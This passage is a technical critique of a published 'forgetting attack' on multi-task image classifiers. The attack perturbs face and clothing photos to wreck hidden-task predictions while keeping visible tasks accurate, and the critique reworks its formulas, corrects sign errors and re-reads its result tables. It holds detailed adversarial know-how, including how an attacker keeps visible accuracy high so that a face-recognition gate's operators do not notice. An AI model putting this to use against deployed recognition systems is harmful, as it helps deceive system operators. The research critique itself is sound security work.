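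The penalty deals with such cases by letting the features leave the line along Δ. To see how, take the usual loss for a yes-or-no task, ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the smiling score and the correct answer is "yes". Assume again that the attacker can reach any feature vector. The lipstick feature then settles at its target of −1.5, since the penalty doesn't depend on it, and the smiling feature settles at the value of s that minimises

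|s + 0.5| + γ · ln(1 + e^(−s))

For γ up to about 1.6, this value is −0.5, the original target. For larger γ it is ln(γ − 1).

| γ | Features | Smiling (visible) | Lipstick (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.5, −1.5) | No | No |
| 1 | (−0.5, −1.5) | No | No |
| 2 | (0.0, −1.5) | On the threshold | No |
| 4 | (1.1, −1.5) | Yes | No |

With γ = 4, the attacker gets the desired result. With γ = 1, the penalty has no effect. Each unit that the smiling feature moves away from −0.5 adds one unit to the distance to the target but reduces the smiling loss by less than one unit, so the feature stays at −0.5.

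Zhe and colleagues used γ = 1 in their main tests of the penalty, which may have been high enough despite the example. If the budget keeps the other features far from their targets, moving the smiling feature adds less to the total distance, and a smaller γ is enough. Several visible tasks or larger head weights can also strengthen the penalty. The effect of a given γ therefore varies across networks, so an attacker can't simply reuse a value that worked on another one.

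### Errors in the published description

The published algorithm for the plain attack has the wrong sign in the line that updates the photograph. It reads, in the notation used here,

x_(t+1) = x_t + α · sign(g)

where g is the gradient of the distance to B′(x). Adding the sign of the gradient increases the distance, but the attack is supposed to reduce it, and both the formula and the surrounding text describe a minimisation. The line should have a minus:

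x_(t+1) = x_t − α · sign(g)

The plus sign probably comes from the standard form of PGD given by Mądry and colleagues, which raises a loss. Kurakin and colleagues use a plus to raise the loss on the correct label and a minus to lower the loss on a label the attacker has chosen. Rozsa and colleagues, whose goal is closest to that of the forgetting attack, also subtract the gradient of the distance.

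Following the printed line would produce a different attack. In the first example, the features would move from (2.0, 1.5) away from (2.2, 1.2), perhaps to (1.8, 1.8). That would make the lipstick answer more secure and the smiling answer less so, the reverse of what the attacker wants. Zhe and colleagues report that the attack greatly reduces performance on hidden tasks while mostly preserving it on visible tasks, so their code very likely used the minus sign.

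A second error is in the penalty, which the published objective computes on the clean photograph x instead of the perturbed photograph x + δ. The visible losses on x don't depend on δ, so their gradient with respect to δ is zero and γ could never influence the result. But γ did make a difference when Zhe and colleagues varied it on clothing images, which suggests that the code evaluated the losses on x + δ.

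The discussion of γ also contradicts itself. According to one sentence, a larger γ increases the damage to both hidden and visible tasks, but according to the next, it reduces the damage to visible tasks and hardly affects the hidden one. Only the second description fits a penalty on the visible losses. The first sentence was probably meant to describe β and the number of fine-tuning passes.

### Choosing the settings without seeing the hidden task

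The attacker has to choose three settings: the number of passes through the data during fine-tuning, the factor β and the penalty weight γ. The plain attack uses only the first. More fine-tuning and a larger β both tend to enlarge the change in the features, but only extra fine-tuning can also alter its direction.

The attacker can't try several settings and keep the one that most damages the hidden task, because it never sees that task's answers. Zhe and colleagues instead use the largest setting at which no visible task loses more than 0.1 in accuracy, which is 10 percentage points because they define accuracy as a fraction.

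The rule relies on damage to the hidden task growing with damage to the visible ones. Zhe and colleagues observed this pattern on clothing images, where they could measure both. An attacker on a real system has to assume it holds there too. It doesn't hold in the first worked example, because the smiling score rises with β while the lipstick score falls. The attacker then couldn't use visible accuracy to decide when to stop increasing β or to detect when the hidden answer had flipped.

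The penalty is meant to protect the visible tasks while leaving the damage to the hidden task largely intact, so when it works, visible accuracy becomes an even less reliable measure of the attack's strength. The instruction to take the largest setting also makes no sense for γ, because raising γ gives the visible tasks more protection. The rule is more workable if it means fixing γ first and then increasing β up to the limit, but many pairs of values could pass the test, and it gives no way to choose between them.

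In their main experiments, Zhe and colleagues report two pairs of values for every task, β = 10 with γ = 0 and β = 20 with γ = 1. The first pair doesn't always satisfy the rule. When the hidden task was garment type and the heads were linear and white-box, it lowered the average accuracy on the visible tasks to about 36 per cent, far more than 10 points below normal.

Allowing a loss of 10 points is also lenient for some systems. If the gate normally recognised 98 per cent of visitors, the rule would allow an attack that reduced this to 88 per cent. A guard would notice the gate turning away about one visitor in eight, but people might not notice the same error rate in a smile detector. An attacker who wanted to avoid suspicion would set a separate limit for each visible task.

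### What the attacker needs

| Requirement | Plain attack | Amplified attack with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Visible heads, or good substitutes | For fine-tuning | For fine-tuning and for every step of the attack |
| A collection of images with visible labels | Yes | Yes |
| The photograph to alter, in advance | Yes | Yes |
| Visible labels for that photograph | No | Yes |
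| The hidden head, its outputs or its labels | No | No |

The backbone's weights are the most useful information for the attacker. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) examines attacks on classifiers that developers tuned from public backbones, varying what the attacker knows about how they built each one. Having the backbone's weights helped the attacker about as much as having all the other information combined. However, these attacks targeted the classifier's own task and had no other tasks to preserve.

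The attacker must also know the correct visible-task labels for the photograph being altered, because the penalty compares the visible heads' predictions on x + δ with those labels. This requirement is easy to overlook because Zhe and colleagues list only a labelled dataset among the attacker's resources. A visitor altering their own picture knows their name and whether they are smiling, but someone altering thousands of strangers' photographs would have to label them all.

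The attacker could avoid this by using the visible heads' answers on the clean photograph instead of the correct labels. This would preserve those answers, including any mistakes. With correct labels, the penalty can also fix some of the mistakes, as in Guo and colleagues' selective attack.

Even the plain attack may have benefited from labels for the photographs under attack. In the experiments, the attacker's tenth of the dataset supplied images for both fine-tuning and making adversarial examples, and Zhe and colleagues don't mention splitting it. If the same photographs served both purposes, the copy had already trained on their visible labels, so B′(x) would tend to give the right visible answers for them. A visitor with a new photograph wouldn't have this advantage.

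The attack takes a moderate amount of computing. The attacker fine-tunes one copy of the backbone and can save it at several points during the run to compare different amounts of training. Testing three of these saved copies with three values of β and three of γ takes 27 trial attacks on a set of labelled images, but no further fine-tuning. An attacker who holds the backbone and the visible heads can do all of this on their own computer without querying the gate. Each photograph then needs one pass through the copy and one through the original to compute Δ, plus about as much computing as ordinary PGD with the same number of rounds.

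## Why forgetting might point at the hidden task

The case for the forgetting attack consists of five claims, the last of which only the amplified version needs:

1. Further training on the visible tasks alone makes the copy of the backbone worse at the hidden task.
2. The damage shows in Δ = B′(x) − B(x), the difference between the copy's features and the original's.
3. A small change to the photograph can move the original backbone's features in much the same way.
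4. The hidden head, which never changes, then gives wrong answers.
5. Moving the features further in the same direction produces more wrong answers.

### Why more training on the visible tasks does harm

The copy might not forget anything. In the classic experiments, a network forgot because it had to learn something new, but the attacker's copy already performs the visible tasks. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which the second task has the same data as the first and further training of the output layer causes no forgetting.

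The attacker's training differs from the owner's in one important way, which is that it has no lipstick term. Let L_h be the lipstick loss and L_v the sum of the visible losses. If the owner trained the network until the total loss stopped falling, the two gradients with respect to the backbone's parameters cancel:

∇L_h + ∇L_v = 0, and therefore −∇L_v = ∇L_h

The attacker leaves lipstick out when training the copy, so the first step follows −∇L_v. This lowers the visible losses, but −∇L_v is also the direction in which the lipstick loss rises fastest. A step of size η raises the lipstick loss by about η‖∇L_h‖². If the gate has several hidden heads, the same step raises the sum of their losses.

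The cancellation is exact only at the start, and only on the photographs used to train the network. If the network fits those photographs almost perfectly, its gradients are close to zero, so removing the lipstick term changes little. The attacker's photographs are new to the network, and errors on the visible tasks can change the backbone in ways unrelated to lipstick. The argument is therefore a reason to expect some harm, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

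Experiments suggest that training a network on a new task damages its old tasks far more than a random change to its weights would. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely the change in a network's weights aligned with the directions in which the old task's loss curves upwards most steeply. Nearly 10 per cent of the change lay along the steepest 0.06 per cent of directions. This alignment made forgetting roughly a thousand times worse than it would be after a random change of the same size. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

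Peng and colleagues attribute forgetting to training on the old task, which leaves weight matrices where a few directions carry most of the signal. The directions to which the old task is sensitive and the new task's gradients both lie in that small subspace. They call training on the new task an implicit adversarial attack on the old one, but this attack changes the weights, and an attacker who can change only the input still has to turn it into a change of pixels.

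### What the head scores show

Zhe and colleagues checked for forgetting in their own networks. They hid one of the five CelebA attributes at a time, fine-tuned the backbone on the other four, and compared the heads' scores before and after. The score is w_1 · B(x), where w_1 holds the head's weights for the answer "yes". In a well-trained network, photographs with the attribute should cluster around a positive score and those without it around a negative one. If the network forgets the attribute, both clusters should move towards zero and become harder to tell apart.

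The plots largely match this expectation. The hidden task's two clusters moved towards zero, while the scores for the visible tasks hardly changed. The clusters for lipstick also moved towards zero, though less than those for smiling. This supports the hypothesis behind the amplified attack.

Scores can move towards zero without causing more errors, though. Suppose the "yes" photographs have an average score of 2, the "no" photographs have an average of −2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is zero. The head is right about 98 per cent of the time. If every score halves, the averages move to 1 and −1, but no score changes sign and accuracy stays the same. If the averages move to 1 and −1 while the standard deviation stays at 1, accuracy falls to 84 per cent because the two clusters overlap more.

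The plotted score also leaves out the head's constant and its weights for "no", so the answer may not change exactly at zero. The plots show the copy's features on clean photographs, so they support the claims about forgetting but can't show that a perturbation reproduces the change in the original backbone.

### Lost information and shifted features

When a head fails on the copy's features, the information it needs may be gone or may still be there in a form the head can't use. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*. Shuffling the order of the features makes every head fail completely, although the features still contain the same information.

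To separate the two cases, the researchers trained a fresh linear head on the changed features and compared it with the old one. In one test, a ResNet learned to classify five kinds of small photograph and then five other kinds. The original head's accuracy on the first five fell from about 85 per cent to 63.6 per cent. A fresh head's accuracy fell only 5.7 points, from 85.8 to 80.1 per cent, so roughly three-quarters of the apparent forgetting came from a mismatch between the features and the old head. After a sequence of ten tasks, the original head's accuracy on the first task had fallen from 82.2 to 20.8 per cent, while a fresh head still reached 64.8 per cent.

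A mismatch is enough for the attack because the gate keeps using its old lipstick head. A new head could still detect lipstick in the altered features, but the operator doesn't retrain the head for each visitor. The attacker's fine-tuning also makes a mismatch more likely for the hidden task than for the visible ones, whose frozen heads discourage drift.

Studies of current networks find both kinds of forgetting. In language models, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that new training mainly disrupts how a model begins its answers and leaves its deeper representations intact. But *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that real loss can also happen. In its simplified network, neurons that have learned one task's feature can lose their alignment with it during fine-tuning and turn towards another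 task's feature, if they were already sufficiently aligned with that second feature.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, followed the average features of each old class as image classifiers moved on to new classes. Without any old examples in the training data, these averages soon stopped differing along the directions that separate the current classes. The network came to treat old classes much like classes it had never seen. Some signal survives in the remaining directions, but in their theory it shrinks at every step by the factor

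1 − ηλ

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, values they used in some experiments, this signal would take about 69,000 steps to halve. Weight decay alone is therefore too slow to explain forgetting during a short fine-tuning run.

The theory also assumes that the old classes disappear from the training images. At the gate, the attacker still has photographs of people wearing lipstick and lacks only the lipstick labels. The features of those photographs still have to support the visible tasks, so they can drift less than the features of a class that has disappeared.

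### Reproducing the change through pixels

The experiments of Sabour and colleagues and of Rozsa and colleagues support the third claim, since their perturbations produced features close to the chosen ones. The resulting features also represented much of what the target features did. When Sabour and colleagues converted an altered image's features back into a picture, the result resembled the target photograph, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

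Even if Δ would harm the lipstick head, the attacker may not be able to produce a change that does. Let g_Δ be the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the features' movement along Δ. With a large β and a small perturbation, the attack comes down to shifting every pixel value by ε in the direction of sign(g_Δ). The lipstick score then changes by approximately

ε · g_lipstick · sign(g_Δ)

This has the same form as the result for a cross-task attack, with Δ in place of a visible head's weights. Δ, which is computed separately for each photograph, therefore stands in for the hidden head. For someone wearing lipstick, the attack works if the pixel changes that increase movement along Δ also tend to lower the lipstick score. If most of Δ is unrelated to lipstick, most of the perturbation budget goes to other changes.

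The network's training also affects how easily changes to pixels can alter its features. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) finds that in adversarially trained networks, optimising an image to activate one feature produces recognisable patterns. Large feature changes in such a network may therefore require visible changes to the photograph.

For ordinary networks, the plain attack tests together how well the original backbone imitates the copy and how the unchanged head responds. It lowered accuracy on smiling from 92.1 to 49.2 per cent, but accuracy on lipstick only from 93.0 to 88.3 per cent. The head scores had also shown more forgetting for smiling than for lipstick. This agreement is expected if the perturbation carries the copy's forgetting over to the original backbone.

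### Forgetting and inversion

A head that has lost all information about a balanced yes-or-no task should be right about half the time. The plain attack's result on smiling is close to that level. The amplified attack, with β = 20 and γ = 1, pushed accuracy well below it, to 30.6 per cent on smiling and 38.6 per cent on lipstick.

On a balanced task, complete forgetting can't produce such low figures. To be wrong much more than half the time, a head must receive features that still depend on the correct answer, but in reverse. This is inversion, and amplification can cause it. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks every lipstick score s to 0.9s. The change is −0.1s, so after amplification the score is

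s · (1 − 0.1β)

At β = 10 the score is zero, and above that its sign reverses, so every "yes" becomes a "no" and vice versa. If a change instead lowers all the scores equally by a large enough amount, the head answers "no" to everyone, which leaves accuracy on a balanced task at 50 per cent.

Real changes are less regular than either of these. In the table, the "yes" photographs again average a score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the "no" photographs mirror them. Fine-tuning changes each score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the second column, it also moves each score 0.4 toward the wrong answer. The figures are accuracy percentages for an attacker who can move the features as far as β requires.

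| β | Random change plus 0.4 against the correct answer | Random change only |
|---|---|---|
| 0, clean photograph | 98 | 98 |
| 1, plain attack | 92 | 96 |
| 5 | 50 | 77 |
| 10 | 35 | 65 |
| 20 | 28 | 58 |
| As β grows without limit | 21 | 50 |

Amplifying a random change lowers accuracy towards 50 per cent but never below it. If the change is instead a small, consistent push against the correct answer, amplifying it lowers accuracy well below 50 per cent, even though the plain attack barely affects accuracy. The lipstick result resembles this second case. Accuracy far below 50 per cent is therefore stronger evidence for the fifth claim than accuracy near 50 per cent.

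When the answers are unbalanced, a head can score below 50 per cent without inverting its answers. If a quarter of the people in the photographs have black hair, a head that always answers "yes" is right only 25 per cent of the time. Only accuracy below the share of the rarer answer rules out a constant response.

Inversion also doesn't prove that the harmful direction came from leaving out the hidden task, because Zhe and colleagues didn't repeat the attack with a copy fine-tuned on all the tasks, including the hidden one.

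### Hidden tasks that resemble visible ones

How much a network forgets one task depends on how similar the next task is. Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks to tell two kinds of image apart, then trained them on a second task that blended the old images and labels with new ones in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends, where the two tasks were moderately similar. Their explanation is that training on one task doesn't affect another if the two depend on separate features, and helps to maintain it if the tasks are nearly identical.

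They support this with a mathematical model in which the features stay fixed and only the output layer changes, the reverse of the attacker's fine-tuning. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an analysis of the features themselves. Forgetting was worse when two tasks used shared features in different directions than when they used separate ones, and it was worse in deeper networks.

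Lipstick and gender are an example of overlapping tasks. In the earlier illustration, the gender head had weights (1, 0) and the lipstick head had weights (0.8, 0.6). Fine-tuning on gender preserves the first feature, but the second can fade. If the second feature fades to zero, the lipstick head predicts lipstick for every woman and no lipstick for every man. If 90 per cent of people fit that pattern, the head's accuracy is 90 per cent, and it misclassifies only women without lipstick and men with it.

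Gender labels also act a little like imperfect lipstick labels. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that keeping even a few old examples in training kept old classes separable. A visible task that usually has the same answer as the hidden task may preserve the hidden task's features in a similar way, which would weaken forgetting.

The plain attack's results partly fit this account. Accuracy on lipstick held up well when gender was among the visible tasks, and accuracy on gender held up fairly well when lipstick was, falling from 97.7 to 89.2 per cent. Smiling isn't as closely correlated with any of the other four attributes, and its accuracy fell by far the most. But black hair has no obvious correlate among them either, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 88.2 to 89.0 per cent, so correlation can't be the whole explanation.

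At the gate, identity is the visible task, which creates a problem for the attacker. When a classifier trains for long enough, the features of training images in the same class converge on the class average, a pattern called neural collapse. If the attacker fine-tunes on identity, the features of an employee's photographs should therefore become more alike. Information about whether she is wearing lipstick would fade from the features, because that varies between her photographs. Information about her gender might not fade, because her gender is the same in all of them. The same applies to her age if the photographs were taken at around the same time.

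Forgetting should therefore work better against changeable attributes than against the gender and age estimates in Zhe and colleagues' scenario. Training on identity might still shift the gender signal away from the old head, but it should do little to remove that signal from the network.

### Backbones that never learned the hidden task

If the gate uses a frozen public backbone, the lipstick loss never influenced the backbone's parameters. The gradients of the hidden and visible losses then need not cancel, and a training step that improves performance on the identity task may worsen performance on the lipstick task, leave it unchanged or even improve it. If Δ has no consistent relation to the lipstick task, amplification should act like the random change in the table and move lipstick accuracy towards 50 per cent, but not below it.

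Neural collapse could also cause inversion. If fine-tuning runs long enough to remove variation that the visible tasks don't need, the lipstick signal could shrink even though nobody trained the backbone to represent it. An attack that amplifies this shrinkage could then reverse the hidden task's answers. Testing the attack on a frozen backbone with a balanced hidden task would help. Accuracy well below half would show that the attack can find a harmful direction even when the hidden task hasn't shaped the backbone.

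Pre-training may weaken forgetting. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that pre-trained networks lost almost no linearly readable information about old tasks, even when training included very few examples from those tasks. The gap between the information in the features and what the heads could use was also smaller when each task had its own head, as at the gate, than when all tasks shared one.

But even if a network keeps the information, the old head may not be able to use it. Davari and colleagues also gave each task its own head, and in networks without pre-training they found a large gap in accuracy between the old head and a fresh one. When they made a ResNet-18 four times as wide, the fresh head's accuracy on the first of ten tasks rose from 64.8 to 70.5 per cent at the end of training. The old head's accuracy barely changed, from 20.8 to 21.2 per cent.

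## What the experiments on face and clothing images show

Zhe and colleagues tested both versions of the forgetting attack on eight hidden tasks. Five are yes-or-no attributes of the faces in CelebA: sex, wavy hair, lipstick, smiling and black hair. The other three classify clothing photographs from DeepFashion by garment type (upper-body, lower-body or full-length), sleeve length (long, short or none) and neckline (V, crew, square or none). Hiding one task left four visible tasks for faces and two for clothing.

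The owner trained a ResNet-18 on 90 per cent of each dataset, and the attacker had the other 10 per cent. The perturbation budget was 8. The researchers ran the attacks in three settings: linear heads with white-box access to the visible heads, non-linear heads with white-box access to the visible heads, and linear heads with black-box access. They compared the results with those of NRDM, dispersion reduction and cross-task attacks. NRDM and dispersion reduction originally ran on a substitute network, but here they ran on the true backbone, so the forgetting attack had no advantage in that respect.

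The paper describes the face tasks inconsistently. It calls CelebA a four-task problem, but its tables list five attributes. Its discussion of the head scores also includes makeup instead of sex, which is the attribute in the tables.

### Damage to the hidden tasks

The table shows accuracy on the hidden task, in per cent, when the heads are linear and the attacker has white-box access to the visible ones. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

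| Hidden task | Clean | NRDM | Dispersion reduction | Cross-task | Plain forgetting | Amplified, β = 10, γ = 0 | Amplified, β = 20, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.66 | 63.46 | 59.27 | 62.81 | 89.16 | 40.22 | 37.44 |
| Wavy hair | 81.20 | 56.45 | 67.29 | 59.21 | 69.28 | 49.98 | 23.73 |
| Lipstick | 93.02 | 60.30 | 48.35 | 51.72 | 88.26 | 46.04 | 38.57 |
| Smiling | 92.11 | 73.84 | 49.18 | 68.34 | 49.17 | 36.81 | 30.59 |
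| Black hair | 88.18 | 66.14 | 75.98 | 76.35 | 88.95 | 72.20 | 41.66 |
| Garment type | 81.83 | 41.50 | 19.60 | 52.15 | 49.20 | 16.00 | 18.88 |
| Sleeves | 85.70 | 44.30 | 52.25 | 48.90 | 62.90 | 18.93 | 17.70 |
| Neckline | 70.88 | 40.10 | 42.60 | 43.92 | 64.65 | 23.58 | 29.33 |

The plain attack's results were erratic. Its best result on faces was on the smiling task, where it tied with dispersion reduction. On each of the other seven tasks, at least one older attack did more damage.

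The amplified attack was much more reliable. With β = 20 and γ = 1, it brought all eight hidden tasks to between 17.70 and 41.66 per cent.

Dispersion reduction left the face heads about as accurate as if they had given the same answer for every photograph. About 76 per cent of CelebA's photographs show people without black hair, and the black-hair head was 75.98 per cent accurate. The heads for the other four face attributes also scored within about a point of what always answering yes or always answering no would score.

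The clothing results support the same conclusion. On the network with non-linear heads, dispersion reduction left garment type, sleeves and neckline at 19.50, 51.78 and 42.15 per cent, almost the same as with linear heads. Heads that gave every photograph the same answer would produce this agreement. Dispersion reduction probably did about as much damage to the hidden tasks as an attack can without reversing the answers.

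The amplified attack's lower scores on faces come largely from inversion. A head that always gave the same answer would be right at least as often as the rarer answer occurs, which in CelebA is about 42 per cent of photographs for sex, 32 per cent for wavy hair, 47 per cent for lipstick and 48 per cent for smiling. Under the attack, the head's accuracy is below that share for all four. Black hair is the exception, since the head was still right on 41.66 per cent of photographs and only about 24 per cent show black hair.

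### The claimed advantage of 20 per cent

Zhe and colleagues claim a 20 per cent advantage over existing attacks, but whether that holds depends on how one interprets the claim. The next table compares the amplified attack (β = 20, γ = 1) with whichever older attack did the most damage to each task.

| Hidden task | Strongest older attack | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Dispersion reduction | 21.8 |
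| Wavy hair | NRDM | 32.7 |
| Lipstick | Dispersion reduction | 9.8 |
| Smiling | Dispersion reduction | 18.6 |
| Black hair | NRDM | 24.5 |
| Garment type | Dispersion reduction | 0.7 |
| Sleeves | NRDM | 26.6 |
| Neckline | NRDM | 10.8 |

Read as percentage points, the advantage is below 20 on four of the eight tasks. The average is 18.2.

This comparison is somewhat harsh, because an attacker who can't see the hidden task can't know which older attack works best on it. Against any one of the three older attacks used throughout, the average advantage is between 22 and 28 points. Measured as a relative fall in accuracy, the advantage over the strongest rival exceeds 20 per cent on every task except garment type. The 20 per cent figure is therefore fair as an average, but the advantage on a particular task can be quite different.

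The advantage on garment type is too small to distinguish from chance. Apart from the cross-task averages, every hidden-task accuracy on clothing is a multiple of 0.025 percentage points, allowing for rounding, which suggests a test set of 4,000 photographs. The lead of 0.7 points would then amount to 29 photographs.

### What happened to the visible tasks

The published tables pair each hidden-task accuracy with a visible-task accuracy, but in the "clean" row both numbers are the hidden task's accuracy. When wavy hair is hidden, for example, both are 81.20 per cent, so the plain attack's visible-task accuracy of 86.03 per cent looks like an improvement of almost 5 points.

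If the accuracy reported for the visible tasks is an average over all four, it should be compared with their average on clean photographs, 92.74 per cent. The apparent gain is then a loss of 6.7 points. The paper doesn't say that the figure is an average, but the clothing results support this reading. A value such as 36.16 can't be one task's accuracy on 4,000 photographs, though it can be the mean of two tasks' accuracies.

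The table sets the visible accuracies against the recomputed clean averages.

| Hidden task | Visible tasks, clean | Plain forgetting | Amplified, β = 10, γ = 0 | Amplified, β = 20, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 88.63 | 98.24 | 94.63 | 99.76 |
| Wavy hair | 92.74 | 86.03 | 94.40 | 99.80 |
| Lipstick | 89.79 | 93.72 | 88.12 | 99.82 |
| Smiling | 90.02 | 93.59 | 94.67 | 99.82 |
| Black hair | 91.00 | 89.50 | 96.25 | 99.68 |
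| Garment type | 78.29 | 91.05 | 36.16 | 93.15 |
| Sleeves | 76.36 | 99.63 | 42.48 | 96.00 |
| Neckline | 83.77 | 95.44 | 66.54 | 97.28 |

The correction changes the results most for the plain attack, showing that this attack reduced performance on the visible tasks when wavy hair or black hair was the hidden task. It barely changes the results for the amplified attack with the penalty, which left every visible-task average well above its clean level.

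The last column looks impressive at face value. When smiling was the hidden task, accuracy on the visible tasks averaged 99.82 per cent, so at most 0.72 per cent of photographs had an error on any visible task. The smiling head was wrong on 69.41 per cent. At least 68.7 per cent of photographs therefore met both of the attacker's conditions, with an error on smiling and none on the visible tasks.

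The rows for the older attacks also repeat the hidden-task figure as the visible-task figure. For NRDM and dispersion reduction, which don't use the heads, the missing numbers can be found in the other columns. With sex hidden, NRDM left the other four attributes at an average of 64.18 per cent. The missing numbers for the cross-task attacks can't be recovered this way. An attack on smiling meant to harm lipstick presumably ruins the smiling answers too, but the tables don't include that damage. Cross-task attacks therefore probably preserve the visible tasks even less well than the printed figures indicate.

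### Non-linear heads and black-box access

The amplified attack with β = 20 and γ = 1 did less well in some of the other settings. In the table, "rival" is the lowest hidden-task accuracy under any of the three older attacks, and the numbers in brackets are the clean averages for the visible tasks.

| Hidden task | Non-linear: rival | Non-linear: hidden | Non-linear: visible | Black-box: rival | Black-box: hidden | Black-box: visible |
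|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 60.64 | 28.86 | 99.61 (88.62) | 59.27 | 49.54 | 99.98 (88.63) |
| Wavy hair | 42.30 | 20.84 | 82.96 (92.71) | 56.45 | 35.62 | 99.81 (92.74) |
| Lipstick | 51.78 | 21.83 | 94.98 (89.80) | 48.35 | 46.69 | 99.87 (89.79) |
| Smiling | 50.03 | 11.39 | 89.24 (90.07) | 49.18 | 22.89 | 99.98 (90.02) |
| Black hair | 67.71 | 32.53 | 93.51 (91.08) | 66.14 | 56.93 | 99.65 (91.00) |
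| Garment type | 19.50 | 18.95 | 67.92 (74.35) | 19.60 | 17.00 | 91.61 (78.29) |
| Sleeves | 37.05 | 36.08 | 70.31 (72.14) | 44.30 | 16.92 | 93.48 (76.36) |
| Neckline | 28.39 | 36.85 | 72.42 (79.94) | 38.64 | 28.92 | 95.53 (83.77) |

With non-linear heads, the attack beat the strongest competing attack by 21 to 39 points on faces. On clothing, its lead was under one point for garment type and sleeves, and for neckline a cross-task attack did 8.5 points more damage.

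The attack also preserved the visible tasks less well. Average accuracy on them fell below its clean level for five of the eight hidden tasks. The largest loss, 9.75 points, came when wavy hair was the hidden task. Between 17 and 68 per cent of those photographs had an error on at least one visible task, depending on how much the errors overlapped. The researchers' rule was that no visible task should lose more than 10 points. An average loss of 9.75 points over four tasks meets that rule only if each task lost between 9 and 10.

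Readers can't reproduce the black-box results from the paper because it doesn't explain how the attacker gets gradients through those heads. Zhe and colleagues also report that black-box access weakens the attack, but they base this on comparing linear heads under black-box access with non-linear heads under white-box access.

The amplified attack did more damage with less access on smiling and all three clothing tasks, compared with the matching linear results. Smiling fell to 22.89 per cent, against 30.59 per cent under white-box access. An attacker with the heads' parameters can do everything that one without them can, so the extra access can't have weakened the attack. Something else must have differed, perhaps the length of fine-tuning or chance in training the copy.

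Such differences can be large. On the same network, the plain attack left black hair at 88.95 per cent with white-box visible heads and at 72.84 per cent with black-box ones. The figure 72.84 also appears for the network with non-linear heads, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The tables give a single number for each case, with no spread over repeated runs. A difference of less than 10 points between two attacks is therefore weak evidence that one is better, and several of the advantages over the older attacks are no larger than that.

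### Why the visible tasks became almost perfect

The visible accuracies on faces are too high to be explained by an attack that simply left the visible tasks alone. When sex was the hidden task, accuracy on the four visible tasks averaged 99.76 per cent. Even if the other three heads made no mistakes, the wavy-hair head must have been right on at least 99.04 per cent of photographs, compared with 81.20 per cent on clean photographs.

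Accuracy on wavy hair rose by about 18 points, which seems too large a gain to come from extra training data alone. The attacker fine-tunes the copy on photographs that the owner never used. Zhe and colleagues argue that this makes the copy better at the visible tasks, and that the perturbation transfers its improved features to the original backbone. Extra data usually helps, but the owner already had nine times as many photographs as the attacker, so another tenth of the dataset should add only a point or so of accuracy on new photographs.

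A more likely cause is that the attacker fine-tuned the copy on the same photographs the attacker later altered. A copy trained for long enough on a photograph can memorise its visible labels, however hard the photograph would otherwise be to classify.

The plain attack on the network with non-linear heads makes this close to certain. The attack has no penalty and uses no label for the photograph when it runs, yet visible accuracy was 99.98 or 99.99 per cent for every face attribute. Even the wavy-hair head must therefore have been right on at least 99.92 per cent of photographs. The correct labels could have reached the result only through the fine-tuned copy.

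The penalty is a second cause, since it uses the true visible labels and can correct answers that were wrong on the clean photograph. The selective attack by Guo and colleagues had the same effect. At their largest budget, attacking depth estimation in indoor scenes raised the segmentation score from 46.56 to 52.83.

Neither cause makes the attack illegitimate. A visitor could label their own photograph and add it to the fine-tuning data before starting. The copy would have to train long enough to memorise the photograph, but the threat model doesn't rule this out.

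For an attacker who alters many new photographs without labelling them, the visible accuracies in the tables are too high by an unknown amount. The damage to the hidden task may also differ. Memorising a photograph probably changes its features more than ordinary fine-tuning would, which gives the attacker a larger Δ to imitate. On a new photograph, Δ could be smaller or point in a different direction. Zhe and colleagues could have settled this by fine-tuning on one half of the attacker's photographs and attacking the other half, using the heads' predictions on the clean photographs in place of the true labels.

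### The missing comparison

The amplified attack takes its direction from forgetting and penalises harm to the visible tasks. NRDM, dispersion reduction and cross-task attacks do neither, so comparing the amplified attack with them can't show which of the two features is responsible for the results.

The experiment that would separate them is a task-agnostic attack with the same penalty. With NRDM, for instance, the attacker would

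maximise ‖B(x + δ) − B(x)‖₂ − γ · L_visible(x + δ)

within the same budget, with the same photographs and the same visible labels. This attack pushes the features as far as possible in any direction that keeps the visible answers right. It needs no fine-tuned copy. Since γ has a different effect in each objective, a fair test would try several values for both attacks and compare the hidden-task accuracies at equal visible accuracy.

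If NRDM with the penalty lowered accuracy on the hidden face attributes to 40 per cent while accuracy on the visible ones stayed near 99, forgetting would be unnecessary. If it lowered hidden accuracy only to what a constant answer would score, or barely changed it, forgetting would be supplying a direction that can't be found with the penalty alone. There is some reason to expect the second outcome, because with linear heads a random direction that doesn't affect the visible heads changes the hidden score very little. But NRDM doesn't move the features in a random direction, and it may move them a long way.

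The amplified attack without the penalty gives partial evidence that forgetting itself is selective, but the two datasets disagree. On faces, with β = 10 and γ = 0, hidden accuracy fell to between 36.81 and 72.20 per cent, while the visible average never dropped more than 1.7 points below its clean level. NRDM harmed hidden and visible attributes alike. The face results for the amplified attack are the best evidence in the paper for selective forgetting, but the reused photographs weaken it because Δ may have contained memorised visible answers.

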